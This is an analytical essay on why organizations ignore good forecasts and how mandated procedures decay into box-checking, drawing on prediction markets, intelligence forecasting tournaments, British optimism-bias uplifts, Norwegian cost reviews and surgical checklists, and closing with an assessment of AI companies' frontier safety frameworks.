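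Companies have been slow to use prediction markets even when the markets performed well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries and found that their forecasts had as much as 25% lower average squared error than those of the companies' experts. American intelligence agencies have likewise not systematically used prediction markets, or polls that combine many people's probabilities, although these often beat traditional analysis. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) drew on interviews with national security professionals and found that the main barriers were bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities and a lack of knowledge about the methods.

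Bureaucratic politics may well include split incentives, since a crowd forecast that beats the analysts' own could reduce their influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* blames internal politics for the failure of attempts to bring forecasting training and probabilities into intelligence analysis. It recommends presenting crowd forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis, never as a substitute. That should make analysts less hostile, but the forecast might then appear outside the regular reports, where, much like a city's new letter, it would need someone to keep producing it and someone to keep reading it. Putting the probability into a report that officials already read would avoid this, but the people who write the report would resist it more.

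Sialkot is an unusual place to draw general lessons from. Its firms are mostly small and family-run, and Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* notes that family-run firms tend to be less well managed and warier of outside help. But Amit Khandelwal, who co-wrote the study, argues in the same piece that conflicts of interest between workers and owners are common everywhere. Large companies may find it easier to adjust one team's pay, but their leaders are further from the people who know whether a method works.

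The diagnosis applies to forecasting more easily than the remedy does. A cutter could prove the value of the die in three minutes, and the owner only had to count the pieces. A forecaster may need years to show that a method is better, so a manager cannot easily pay for a demonstration. Rewarding people for completing the procedure is quicker, but they may then fill in the forms without changing their estimates. The payments would also have to be larger, because the cutter risked part of his wage, while a manager who forecasts honestly can lose the whole project.

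City letters are an easier case than most forecasts because they seldom bring bad news. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List showed policymakers the results of a large trial in which a widely used program had proved ineffective. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the program but also wanted fewer experiments. An organization that keeps getting unwelcome forecasts may likewise want fewer of them, as NASA did with its early risk estimates. However, leaders give far more attention to a billion-dollar project than to a reminder about parking fines, and the city officials said they most needed attention from leaders.

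A routine also achieves less for a forecast than for a letter, because a manager can still ignore the forecast. Making a method compulsory can create a routine, but it ensures only that someone carries out the procedure. For the result to change decisions, the routine must include a point at which a bad forecast stops or alters the project, and whoever decides at that point must not lose by acting on it. An AI company that gives its safety team a fixed step before each release has created the routine, but if the team's managers are responsible for meeting the launch date, the incentives are still split.

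## What forecasters and managers are held accountable for

Whether acting on a bad forecast hurts a manager depends on what superiors evaluate afterwards. They evaluate the result under outcome accountability and how the manager made the decision under process accountability, so the same decision can be rated well under one system and badly under the other.

### A careful manager and a lucky one

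Suppose Anna and Ben each manage a project of a kind that finishes late 40% of the time. A late finish costs the company 100 unless the manager has paid 20 in advance for backup capacity. Anna follows the base rate, the share of similar past projects that finished late, and buys the backup. Ben trusts his detailed schedule and buys nothing. Both projects finish on time.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
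| Expected cost when deciding | 20 | 40 |
| Actual cost | 20 | 0 |
| Under outcome accountability | Looks wasteful | Looks efficient |
| Under process accountability | Looks careful | Looks careless |

Anna made the better decision, but 60% of such projects finish on time, so Ben will usually look better. An ambitious manager who runs one project every few years therefore has a reason to ignore the base rate. The problem shrinks with more results to judge. If each manager runs ten independent projects, Anna spends 200, and Ben spends less only if at most one of his projects is late, which happens about one time in twenty. Outcome accountability is therefore much fairer to someone who forecasts weekly sales than to someone who builds tunnels. Penalties for false forecasts have the same weakness if officials infer dishonesty from a single bad result.

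Process accountability protects Anna from blame for bad luck, but only if her superiors can recognize a good process. Ben could write a long memo on why his project differs from earlier ones, and a reviewer who checks only that a memo exists will approve it. The prescribed process may also be wrong for the case. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

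### When having to explain a judgment helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that expecting to justify a judgment can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People become more self-critical mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Because they can't tell what the audience wants to hear, they have to anticipate objections from every side. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks how they reached the judgment and has a legitimate reason for asking.

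People find it easiest to adopt their audience's views when they know them, and they defend what they have said once they have committed themselves. The sponsor of a railway is often in both positions, because the minister plainly wants the railway and the sponsor has already published an estimate. An outside review of an AI company's risk report would therefore do more good if the company's staff knew it was coming before they reached their conclusions.

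These conditions are uncommon. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Forecasting the cost of a controversial railway is politically charged and involves a large element of chance. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on either kind of task, and sometimes made it worse.

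### Ten months of scored forecasts

Most of the earlier experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 forecasters for ten months in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test before a certain date, and could revise them at any time.

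Everyone in the main experiment first received training that included looking for a reference class. The researchers then randomly assigned the forecasters to one of three systems:

- Outcome accountability: only accuracy counted.
- Process accountability: accuracy did not count. Half the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings that other trained forecasters gave to the written explanations.
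- Hybrid accountability: accuracy and process counted equally.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores. Their version adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The last column below shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every two-answer question to get the same score.

| System | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability |
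|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The gaps between outcome and process accountability (0.23 standard deviations) and between hybrid and process accountability (0.15) were both small. In a separate comparison, the gap between forecasters accountable for outcomes and those with no accountability was larger, at 0.49 standard deviations. But the researchers caution that they did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random, and that this group also received no feedback, which could explain part of the difference.

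The advantage of outcome accountability was weaker for individual forecasters than for group averages. For individuals, it was slight on one measure of error and could have been due to chance on another. The outcome group was no more accurate than the process group on early questions but was more accurate on later ones, which suggests that its members learned more from their results. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

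Process accountability produced better explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, whichever group the explanation came from. An organization whose forecasters need to learn from one another might therefore accept slightly less accuracy in exchange for better explanations, or use the hybrid system to get most of both benefits.

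Chang and colleagues tried only one design for each system, and they acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the process group. The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well, since it had more than 130 questions with clear answers and regular feedback, which managers of large projects lack.

### Blame for the last mistake

Intelligence agencies usually face a cruder kind of outcome accountability, in which critics react to one failure at a time. Critics blamed American agencies for failing to connect scattered clues before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for connecting too much when Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, an agency warns more readily and raises more false alarms. When critics complain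 about those, it becomes more reluctant to warn, until it misses something again.

Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to explain the problem. The theory has separate measures for how well people distinguish two kinds of cases and how readily they raise the alarm. Suppose analysts give every country a score for instability. Scores average 0 for stable countries and 1 for unstable ones, and in each group they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agency issues a warning whenever a country's score exceeds the agency's threshold.

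| Situation | Threshold | Unstable countries missed | False alarms among stable countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| After criticism for a miss | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| After criticism for a false alarm | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Better analysis: unstable countries average 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires better analysis, and an agency has to score many forecasts to learn which methods improve its analysis. But scoring gives critics more mistakes to point to. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies protect themselves with estimates too vague to be wrong. In their invented example, an agency reports that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its present policy but that a new leadership raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts", so it could claim to have been right whatever happened.

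Agencies defended their wording by arguing that numbers suggest too much precision and that the events they forecast are unique. Tetlock and Mellers reply that readers interpret words such as "might" and "likely" very differently, so vague words hide the uncertainty. They concede that one surprise does not prove a forecast wrong, so a fair check requires many forecasts, just as checking cost estimates requires many estimates.

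Tetlock and Mellers describe how intelligence agencies held analysts accountable for their process. Managers rated analysts on whether they followed official standards of good analysis, and the agencies required training in techniques meant to counter bias. The agencies had no evidence that these techniques made forecasts more accurate, and Tetlock and Mellers urged them to check whether analysts with better ratings made better forecasts.

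This account of the agencies is an argument unsupported by experiment. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knew how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve. They also recognize that elected politicians may prefer vagueness. With scored probabilities, a politician might have to say how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one attack on an American city, and any answer would be unpopular.

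### How accurate the tournaments and markets were

From 2010, IARPA funded two programs that did score forecasts. One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. The other was the tournament in which Chang's forecasters took part. Its teams mostly asked people for probabilities directly and looked for the best way to combine them. The winners, the Good Judgment Project, trained their forecasters, grouped them into teams and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records. According to Samotin and colleagues, the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the market's. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, so they have a stake in the case they make for scoring.

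The evidence that the market forecast more accurately than traditional intelligence reports is open to question. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, experienced analysts converted them into probabilities. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a reply to the study, notes that these analysts had first stated their own forecasts. If their own views influenced how they read the reports, the study partly measured the analysts' accuracy instead of the reports'.

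The company markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied provide cleaner comparisons. At Ford, the market's average squared error for weekly car sales was 26% lower than that of the official expert forecast. With sales figures for only six models over 13 weeks, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google the error was 27% lower for questions about demand, and at Koch Industries it was 8 to 9% lower for economic figures. The Google and Koch results are statistically stronger, but the expert forecasts used for comparison were weaker. The experts had only set the ranges or midpoints that traders bet on, and may have put less effort into them than Ford's forecasters put into theirs.

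The markets had their own biases. Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. A project's team members and their friends were more likely to bet on the optimistic side, while other experienced employees bet against them and earned more. Ford's market on possible new car features greatly overestimated how well focus groups would receive features that employees felt lukewarm about. Ford still announced in 2011 that it had decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier because of trading in this market, so at least one company changed a decision because of a market's result.

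### How the programs ended

The intelligence market closed in 2020, when its funding ran out. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it in its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, had taken over the market but then gave it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside its research mission. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts like the tournament's into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the tournament's training course.

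Google's first market, Prophit, opened in 2005, and about a fifth of the company's employees placed bets in its first three years. Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, reports that the company saw it as a trial for a public product. American gambling laws were an obstacle, and Google's attempt to win over regulators failed after the financial crisis made new financial products unpopular. With no public launch expected, the team could not get more engineers, its members moved on, and the market settled its last bets in 2011. Bo Cowgill, who co-founded the market and later co-authored the study of company markets, regretted that the team had not treated the internal market as worth running for its own sake.

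Dan Schwarz built a prototype prediction market at Waymo, a self-driving car company, to forecast its safety measures. A vice president there said the forecasts would help spread information across divisions, but added that this conflicted with his own division's aim of restricting it. Schwarz found no support among managers and moved to Google, where he launched a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had used it, but few managers would give it resources.

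A bad forecast of demand for Google's data centers could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so the data centers seemed an ideal customer for Gleangen. Most of the managers responsible for the forecasts accepted that Gleangen would make them more accurate. But hundreds of people produced or used the forecasts, and the managers were in effect under process accountability: the company rewarded them for making the process transparent and easy to adjust, not for accuracy. They had little to gain from using Gleangen, and they risked disrupting a process that also determined which parts of Google got scarce equipment.

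Gleangen eventually got paid staff and was still running in August 2024. Earlier that summer, an Anthropic employee announced that the AI company had also started an internal market, with a "focus on decision-makers".

### Did fear of a record end them?

A popular explanation, which some insiders believe, is that scored forecasting fails because it creates a record of who was wrong. One interviewee, speculating about other people's motives, thought middle managers in the intelligence agencies would be apprehensive because scoring "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Of the 25 interviewees, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics, but Samotin and colleagues used this category for several problems, including the lack of any office responsible for the prediction market. They also mainly asked how to make future programs last, which is a slightly different question from why this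 one ended.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with projects. One of the projects became a well-known debacle. The markets threatened these managers mainly by recording the projects' prospects, not individual forecasters' mistakes. If a market gives a product a 20% chance of launching on time, the product's sponsor can't later say that nobody expected a delay.

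Even these cases have other possible explanations. The managers may already have known about the trouble and not wanted to discourage their staff. A market that forecasts the failure of an important product can also create inside information, which may force a company to restrict its employees' share trading or warn investors early. Google avoided markets on its advertising revenue for this reason. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name the companies, so others cannot check what happened.

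An executive can also respond well to an embarrassing forecast. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders on Prophit, its internal prediction market, thought it had little chance of filling the job in the next quarter. Another executive joked about the forecast to the whole company, claiming to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. The intelligence community's prediction market attracted thousands of participants even though it scored their forecasts, but the analysts who most feared a bad score may never have joined.

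Cost and thin participation, two of the simpler explanations, have little support. Google's prizes for Prophit came to $10,000 a quarter. Staff time was a larger burden, since Schwarz wrote, traded on and resolved over a thousand markets in 18 months alongside his regular job, but still small next to the data-center spending he hoped to improve. Koch's market had only 57 traders and still did better than the experts' figures. Good design may also help small markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets where software always offered a price were more accurate than markets where traders had to find someone to trade with.

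A bigger reason is that no user needed the answers. Of the interviewees, 56% mentioned decision makers' lack of interest. One said that most important choices do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%, and another said that the tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Gleangen had the same problem with its 2022 forecasting contest on large language models. Contestants forecast when Google would add the models to Gmail, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schwarz realized that executives would have wanted to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Many people also did not know that the forecasts were good. One intelligence analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues with no real job.

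Fear of blame therefore seems to be a secondary cause for most of these programs, but a major one where a forecast concerns a manager's own project. Schwarz says forecasts about competitors cause almost none of the trouble that forecasts about internal progress do. The questions in Koch's market were almost entirely about outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, and the market was still running after almost five years. But it may have lasted because a senior manager in strategic planning started it and chose the participants, rather than because of its questions. A company could test whether the subject of a forecast matters by giving the same managers forecasts about their own and competitors' projects and seeing which they stop using.

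Lack of interest and fear of blame are also hard to tell apart in interviews. An official who calls a probability useless may mean that it is irrelevant to the decision, or that it would be awkward to have on file if things went wrong. Most interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought one senior champion could overcome it, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every report. A champion would have a harder time if the officials at the top themselves preferred vague estimates.

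Samotin and colleagues also asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, and 60% said yes. This would be a form of process accountability, since analysts could reject the forecast but would have to say why. Opponents thought analysts would not take a compulsory step seriously, and one predicted that it would "incentivize checking a box".

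## What happened when use was made compulsory

Governments and hospital systems have sometimes made a corrective procedure compulsory, so there is some evidence on whether people then take it seriously or just complete the paperwork. The most direct comparison involves reference class forecasting, which a British ministry and an American professional association endorsed within two years of each other. Only the ministry could withhold money from planners who ignored it.

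### Two endorsements

In a 2003 revision of the Green Book, the UK Treasury stated that appraisers tend to be too optimistic and recommended that they adjust their estimates using data from past projects. Flyvbjerg reports, however, that the Treasury let it be understood that funding for large projects would depend on such adjustments. The Department for Transport published its uplifts in August 2004, and from then on local authorities had to use them when they asked the department or the Treasury to fund a transport project.

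The American Planning Association's endorsement of April 2005 was at least as clear. It recommended reference class forecasting by name and told planners never to rely solely on conventional engineering forecasts. But the association does not pay for railways or approve them, so planners could ignore the advice without losing funding or approval. Park found that the method was still not widely used sixteen years later. Cantarelli and colleagues list nine countries whose governments have required the method or used it on individual projects, and the United States is not among them.

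The British and American cases differed in more than money. The British department had paid for a table of uplifts, so a planner only had to look up a percentage, while American planners had no official table to use. The American endorsement also followed a study of errors in demand forecasts, whereas the British uplifts corrected cost estimates. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the British uptake was due to the threat of losing funds.

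### Who checked the British estimates

The promoter of a British project normally applies the uplift, and officials check it. *Managing Megaprojects* (Groom and Armendariz, 2021) describes how these checks varied with a project's size. Each department could approve spending up to a limit, which was £50 million for local transport projects. The Treasury also had to approve projects above that limit. Projects costing more than £1 billion over their lifetime went to a panel of senior officials and outside experts, which could approve them, attach conditions or halt them.

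Much of this enforcement came years after the rule. The government created the panel in 2007. In 2010 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, was still calling for a mandatory system of checks on high-risk projects. The government set up an authority to run one in 2011.

The promoter of Edinburgh's tram settled for a smaller allowance than the official uplifts, which the parliament's reviewer, Ove Arup, later applied. Arup had no stake in getting the tram approved, but it could only advise. The Scottish Executive was a main funder of the tram, so the promoter may not have faced the funding condition that applied to projects seeking money from London.

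The promoter had a risk policy, hired advisers and set out to eliminate, transfer, reduce and quantify risks, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*. The line the city eventually built was different from the one Arup had reviewed and was estimated to cost £545 million. The Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts the total cost, including a later extension, at more than £1,043 million, which is at least 91% over the estimate.

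*Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (The Edinburgh Reporter, 2023) reports that the inquiry recommended that the business case for any future light railway include a risk assessment that accounts for optimism bias. The Department for Transport had made this a condition of its own funding nineteen years earlier. By 2019 Edinburgh's council had included an allowance for optimism bias in its business case for the tram extension.

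### The current British rules

The UK Treasury now uses firmer language. Under *The Green Book 2026*, departments must raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits at the start of an appraisal. They should base the size of each adjustment on their own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies. Departments without good data can use the generic percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*.

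For transport, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) sets out four steps: classify the project, identify its stage of development, apply the uplift and test how the result changes with other uplifts. The department has since replaced this edition, as the web page for the Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* notes. The 2024 uplifts were:

| Type of project | Early business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
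|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |

The last column matches the average overruns in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, with the British average for roads and the international average for the others. A promoter who wants a lower uplift needs evidence, and the department chooses the final uplift when it decides on funding.

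However, the uplift applies only to the economic case, in which officials judge whether a project is worth its cost. Suppose a road has a base cost of £100 million and benefits of £140 million. The early uplift would raise its estimated cost to £146 million, more than its benefits, and the road would fail. The final uplift would raise the estimate to only £120 million, and the road would pass. The amount set aside for overruns is decided in a separate part of the business case, where the department considers the project's own risk assessment more appropriate than the uplift. That assessment is an inside view, and the department warns that every step of it is open to bias.

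The 2024 guidance also continued to apply uplifts only to costs. For benefits, it called only for tests of how the result changes under different assumptions, so a promoter could follow it closely and still present an uncorrected forecast of passenger numbers.

### Three ways around an uplift

A promoter who expects an uplift can offset it by starting from a lower estimate. At the final stage, the rail uplift multiplies the base cost by 1.3, so understating the base cost by 23% cancels it. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this, and Groom and Armendariz raise the same concern, but neither group measures how often it happens.

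If promoters did this routinely, updating the uplifts would make matters worse. Suppose projects that cost 100 have base estimates of 80, so the department introduces a 25% uplift. Promoters who still want a total of 80 now submit 64. The final cost of 100 is 56% above 64, so the department raises the uplift to 56%, and promoters submit 51.

The British road data show no such spiral. The median overrun above the base estimate was 15% in the 2004 class, where about three-quarters of the roads were British, and 18% for the 202 British roads in the 2020 data. But the newer data probably include many roads planned before the rule, which would hide much of any change.

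A promoter can also claim to have reduced the risks. A £100 million railway with a 30% uplift has an adjusted cost of £130 million. If the promoter spends £3 million on ground surveys and claims they will prevent half of the expected overrun, the total falls to £118 million. But if the surveys prevent only £5 million of overruns, the expected cost is £128 million. Officials can check that the surveys took place, but they have to judge how much the surveys will save, and Cantarelli and colleagues find no statistical basis for setting the reduction.

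Costing specific risks separately does not necessarily lower the total allowance for risk. In the 2012 estimate for the first phase of HS2, planners added £2.2 billion for specific construction risks and £4.2 billion for optimism bias to a base cost of £9.9 billion. They had reduced the optimism bias allowance to reflect the risks already costed, but the two allowances together came to 64% of the base cost, close to the Treasury's maximum of 66% for unusual civil engineering. Even with both allowances, the estimate proved far too low.

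The third problem is that managers may spend a reserve because they have it. Flyvbjerg recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and strict cost control. The Treasury goes further, saying departments should normally keep the contingency out of project managers' control. This removes the temptation only if managers can't easily get the money by asking for it.

### Norway's outside reviewers

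Norway requires outsiders to check the cost estimates for large public projects, though it does not require reference class forecasting. Since 2000, consultants hired by the finance ministry have reviewed the cost of every such project before parliament funds it. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, before the cabinet chooses what kind of project to pursue. Svejvig (2025), in *PROGRAM DENMARK*, gives the current thresholds as 1 billion kroner for infrastructure and 300 million for IT.

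At the second review, the consultants check the agency's base estimate and analyze the risks independently. They then calculate two budgets, one with a 50% chance of being enough and one with an 85% chance. The agency has to manage the project within roughly the lower budget. Parliament approves an amount close to the higher one and keeps the difference in reserve, which the agency can use only if it justifies the overrun. The consultants also identify what the agency could cut if costs rise.

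This arrangement makes all three tricks harder because outsiders check the base estimate and examine the claims about reducing risk, and the agency does not control the reserve. Of 78 projects that Groom and Armendariz describe, 61 (78%) stayed within the higher budget. This is slightly below the intended 85%, but the shortfall could be due to chance. About half stayed within the lower budget, as intended.

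Of 65 projects that had gone through the first review by March 2015, 21% did not move on to the next phase. The government rejected 6% outright and sent 9% back for more work, and the rest of the 21% were withdrawn or put on hold. These figures do not show how many projects would have stopped without a review.

Denmark relies more on fixed reserves. At final approval it adds 30% to railway budgets and 15% to road budgets, and it also requires outside reviews of projects above 250 million kroner. Svejvig's draft figures compare average overruns in the two countries, with negative numbers for projects that came in under budget:

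| Type of project | Norway | Denmark, under its current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large IT projects | 2% (13 projects) | 80% (6 projects) |
| Major roads | −4.5% (9 projects) | −42% (10 projects) |
| Major railways | −5.4% (9 projects) | −24% (12 projects) |

Denmark did much worse than Norway on IT, though one project that overran by 402% accounts for most of its average. On roads and railways it stayed further below budget, but Svejvig warns that these data are very early and need more checking. If the road figures are right, Danish managers did not spend their reserves just because they had them. However, a 15% reserve can't by itself explain a 42% underrun, so either the base estimates must have been too high or construction became cheaper after the budgets were set.

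### A checklist that seemed to work until it was required

Compliance is harder to verify with surgical checklists, because a reviewer can recalculate an uplift but can't tell from a completed form whether a surgical team had the required conversation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. The study recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward. Local teams introduced it with lectures, written materials and direct guidance.

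Ontario tried a mandate on a much larger scale. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward. The study covered more than 200,000 operations and adjusted for differences between patients.

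| Study and outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both falls in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, and neither fall in Ontario was.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed there because "it was not actually used". Hospitals reported very high compliance, but these were self-reports. Leape's explanation is plausible because Biffl and colleagues saw teams in Colorado skip many items in hospitals that had adopted the checklist. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations in Ontario, so their data can't confirm it.

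The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements during the same period could have contributed, and staff who know researchers are watching may work more carefully. The study's hospitals also differed from Ontario's, which had fewer deaths to prevent. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. In the other four, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

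The results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's figures are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit. They also measure the effect of a government requiring the checklist, which may differ from its effect when a surgical team uses it properly. For a health minister deciding whether to require it, Ontario is the better evidence.

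### Why organizations adopt the form alone

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why decoupling happens. Organizations gain support and resources by having the procedures outsiders expect, whether or not those procedures help. If a procedure gets in the way of the work, they keep the two separate. They also avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap. Schools, for example, kept careful records of teachers' qualifications but seldom inspected their teaching.

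On this account, decoupling should be most common where an organization benefits from reporting that it follows a rule and nobody observes the work. Ontario's requirement fits that description, and a law that requires an AI company only to publish a safety policy could fit it too. But staff may also depart from a rule because they lack time or training, or because a step is pointless in their case, so a gap between the rule and the work does not prove that anyone wanted only the appearance of compliance.

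The theory also suggests how promoters will evade an uplift. The percentage is easy to check, so they will probably apply it correctly and instead adjust the base estimate or their claims about reducing risk. An official who checks only the percentage will find full compliance. Norway's reviewers also examine the base estimate and the claims, which probably matters more than which forecasting method they use.

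Reviewing estimates achieves little if the findings have no consequences. In 2013 the National Audit Office reviewed HS2 and found that the calculation of benefits and costs for the first phase had twice contained errors. It also estimated a funding gap of £3.3 billion over four years. The office had no authority to stop the project, which went ahead. Groom and Armendariz report that many commentators thought the government had not dealt with the office's concerns. Norway's reviewers cannot stop a project either, but the cabinet and parliament receive their findings before deciding whether to proceed.

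Someone also has to compare the results with the forecasts. Otherwise, a government can count how many promoters applied the rule but can't tell whether their forecasts improved. The record of the reviewed projects is known because a Norwegian university runs a research program that tracks them. Groom and Armendariz found that Britain had never officially evaluated the effect of its uplifts, so the best evidence comes from Park's study.

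These cases are too few to show which safeguard matters most, and Norway introduced several of them together. It introduced them because people were worried about runaway costs, so its politicians may already have wanted accurate estimates. A government that wants its favorite projects approved could copy the reviews and ignore the findings.

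## Which safety practices AI companies use and which the law requires

AI companies publish safety policies much as Ontario's hospitals reported their use of checklists, and in both cases outsiders have trouble finding out what is done in practice. There is less doubt about what the companies should do. A safety practice counts as known if most experts recommend it or if other hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already treat it as standard.

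For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether the leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every one. Nearly all of them (98%) supported assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit it, restricting how people use it, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

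So by 2023 experts had endorsed the practices, the second of the four stages of adoption. Since then companies have put many of them in writing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish policies on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that had kept the promise and six that had not, including the French company Mistral. It is harder to establish whether companies carry out the practices and whether the results change what they release.

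### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Most cover two to four kinds of risk, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't easily stop it.

A good framework is built around if-then rules. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are. For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a known virus, the company might sell it only if expert testers repeatedly fail to get that guidance out of it. The framework should also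 name who runs the tests, who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

A rule like this works like a scoring formula in hiring, because the company decides what a test result will mean before it knows the result. In both cases, the company loses this advantage if managers can override the rule or formula without limit.

Companies' safety frameworks vary a good deal in precision. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Most other frameworks use words such as "meaningful" without specifying how much help to an attacker would count.

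### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI assessed the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the practice, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A statement that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The criteria form four groups, each making up a quarter of the total score.

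| Part of the framework | Median of 12 companies | Highest company | Best version of every item combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian company, had the lowest overall score, 8%. The evaluators deliberately used a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and they say low scores may be natural in a field this young. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it took a third of the precautions it should have taken.

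The scores for individual items are more informative. Companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did worst on these:

- Looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet: no company scored above 10%.
- Letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference: all twelve scored zero.
- Measures against loss of control: the median was 6%.
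- A senior executive responsible for risk, a management committee for risk, and a central team that coordinates risk work: the median for each was zero.

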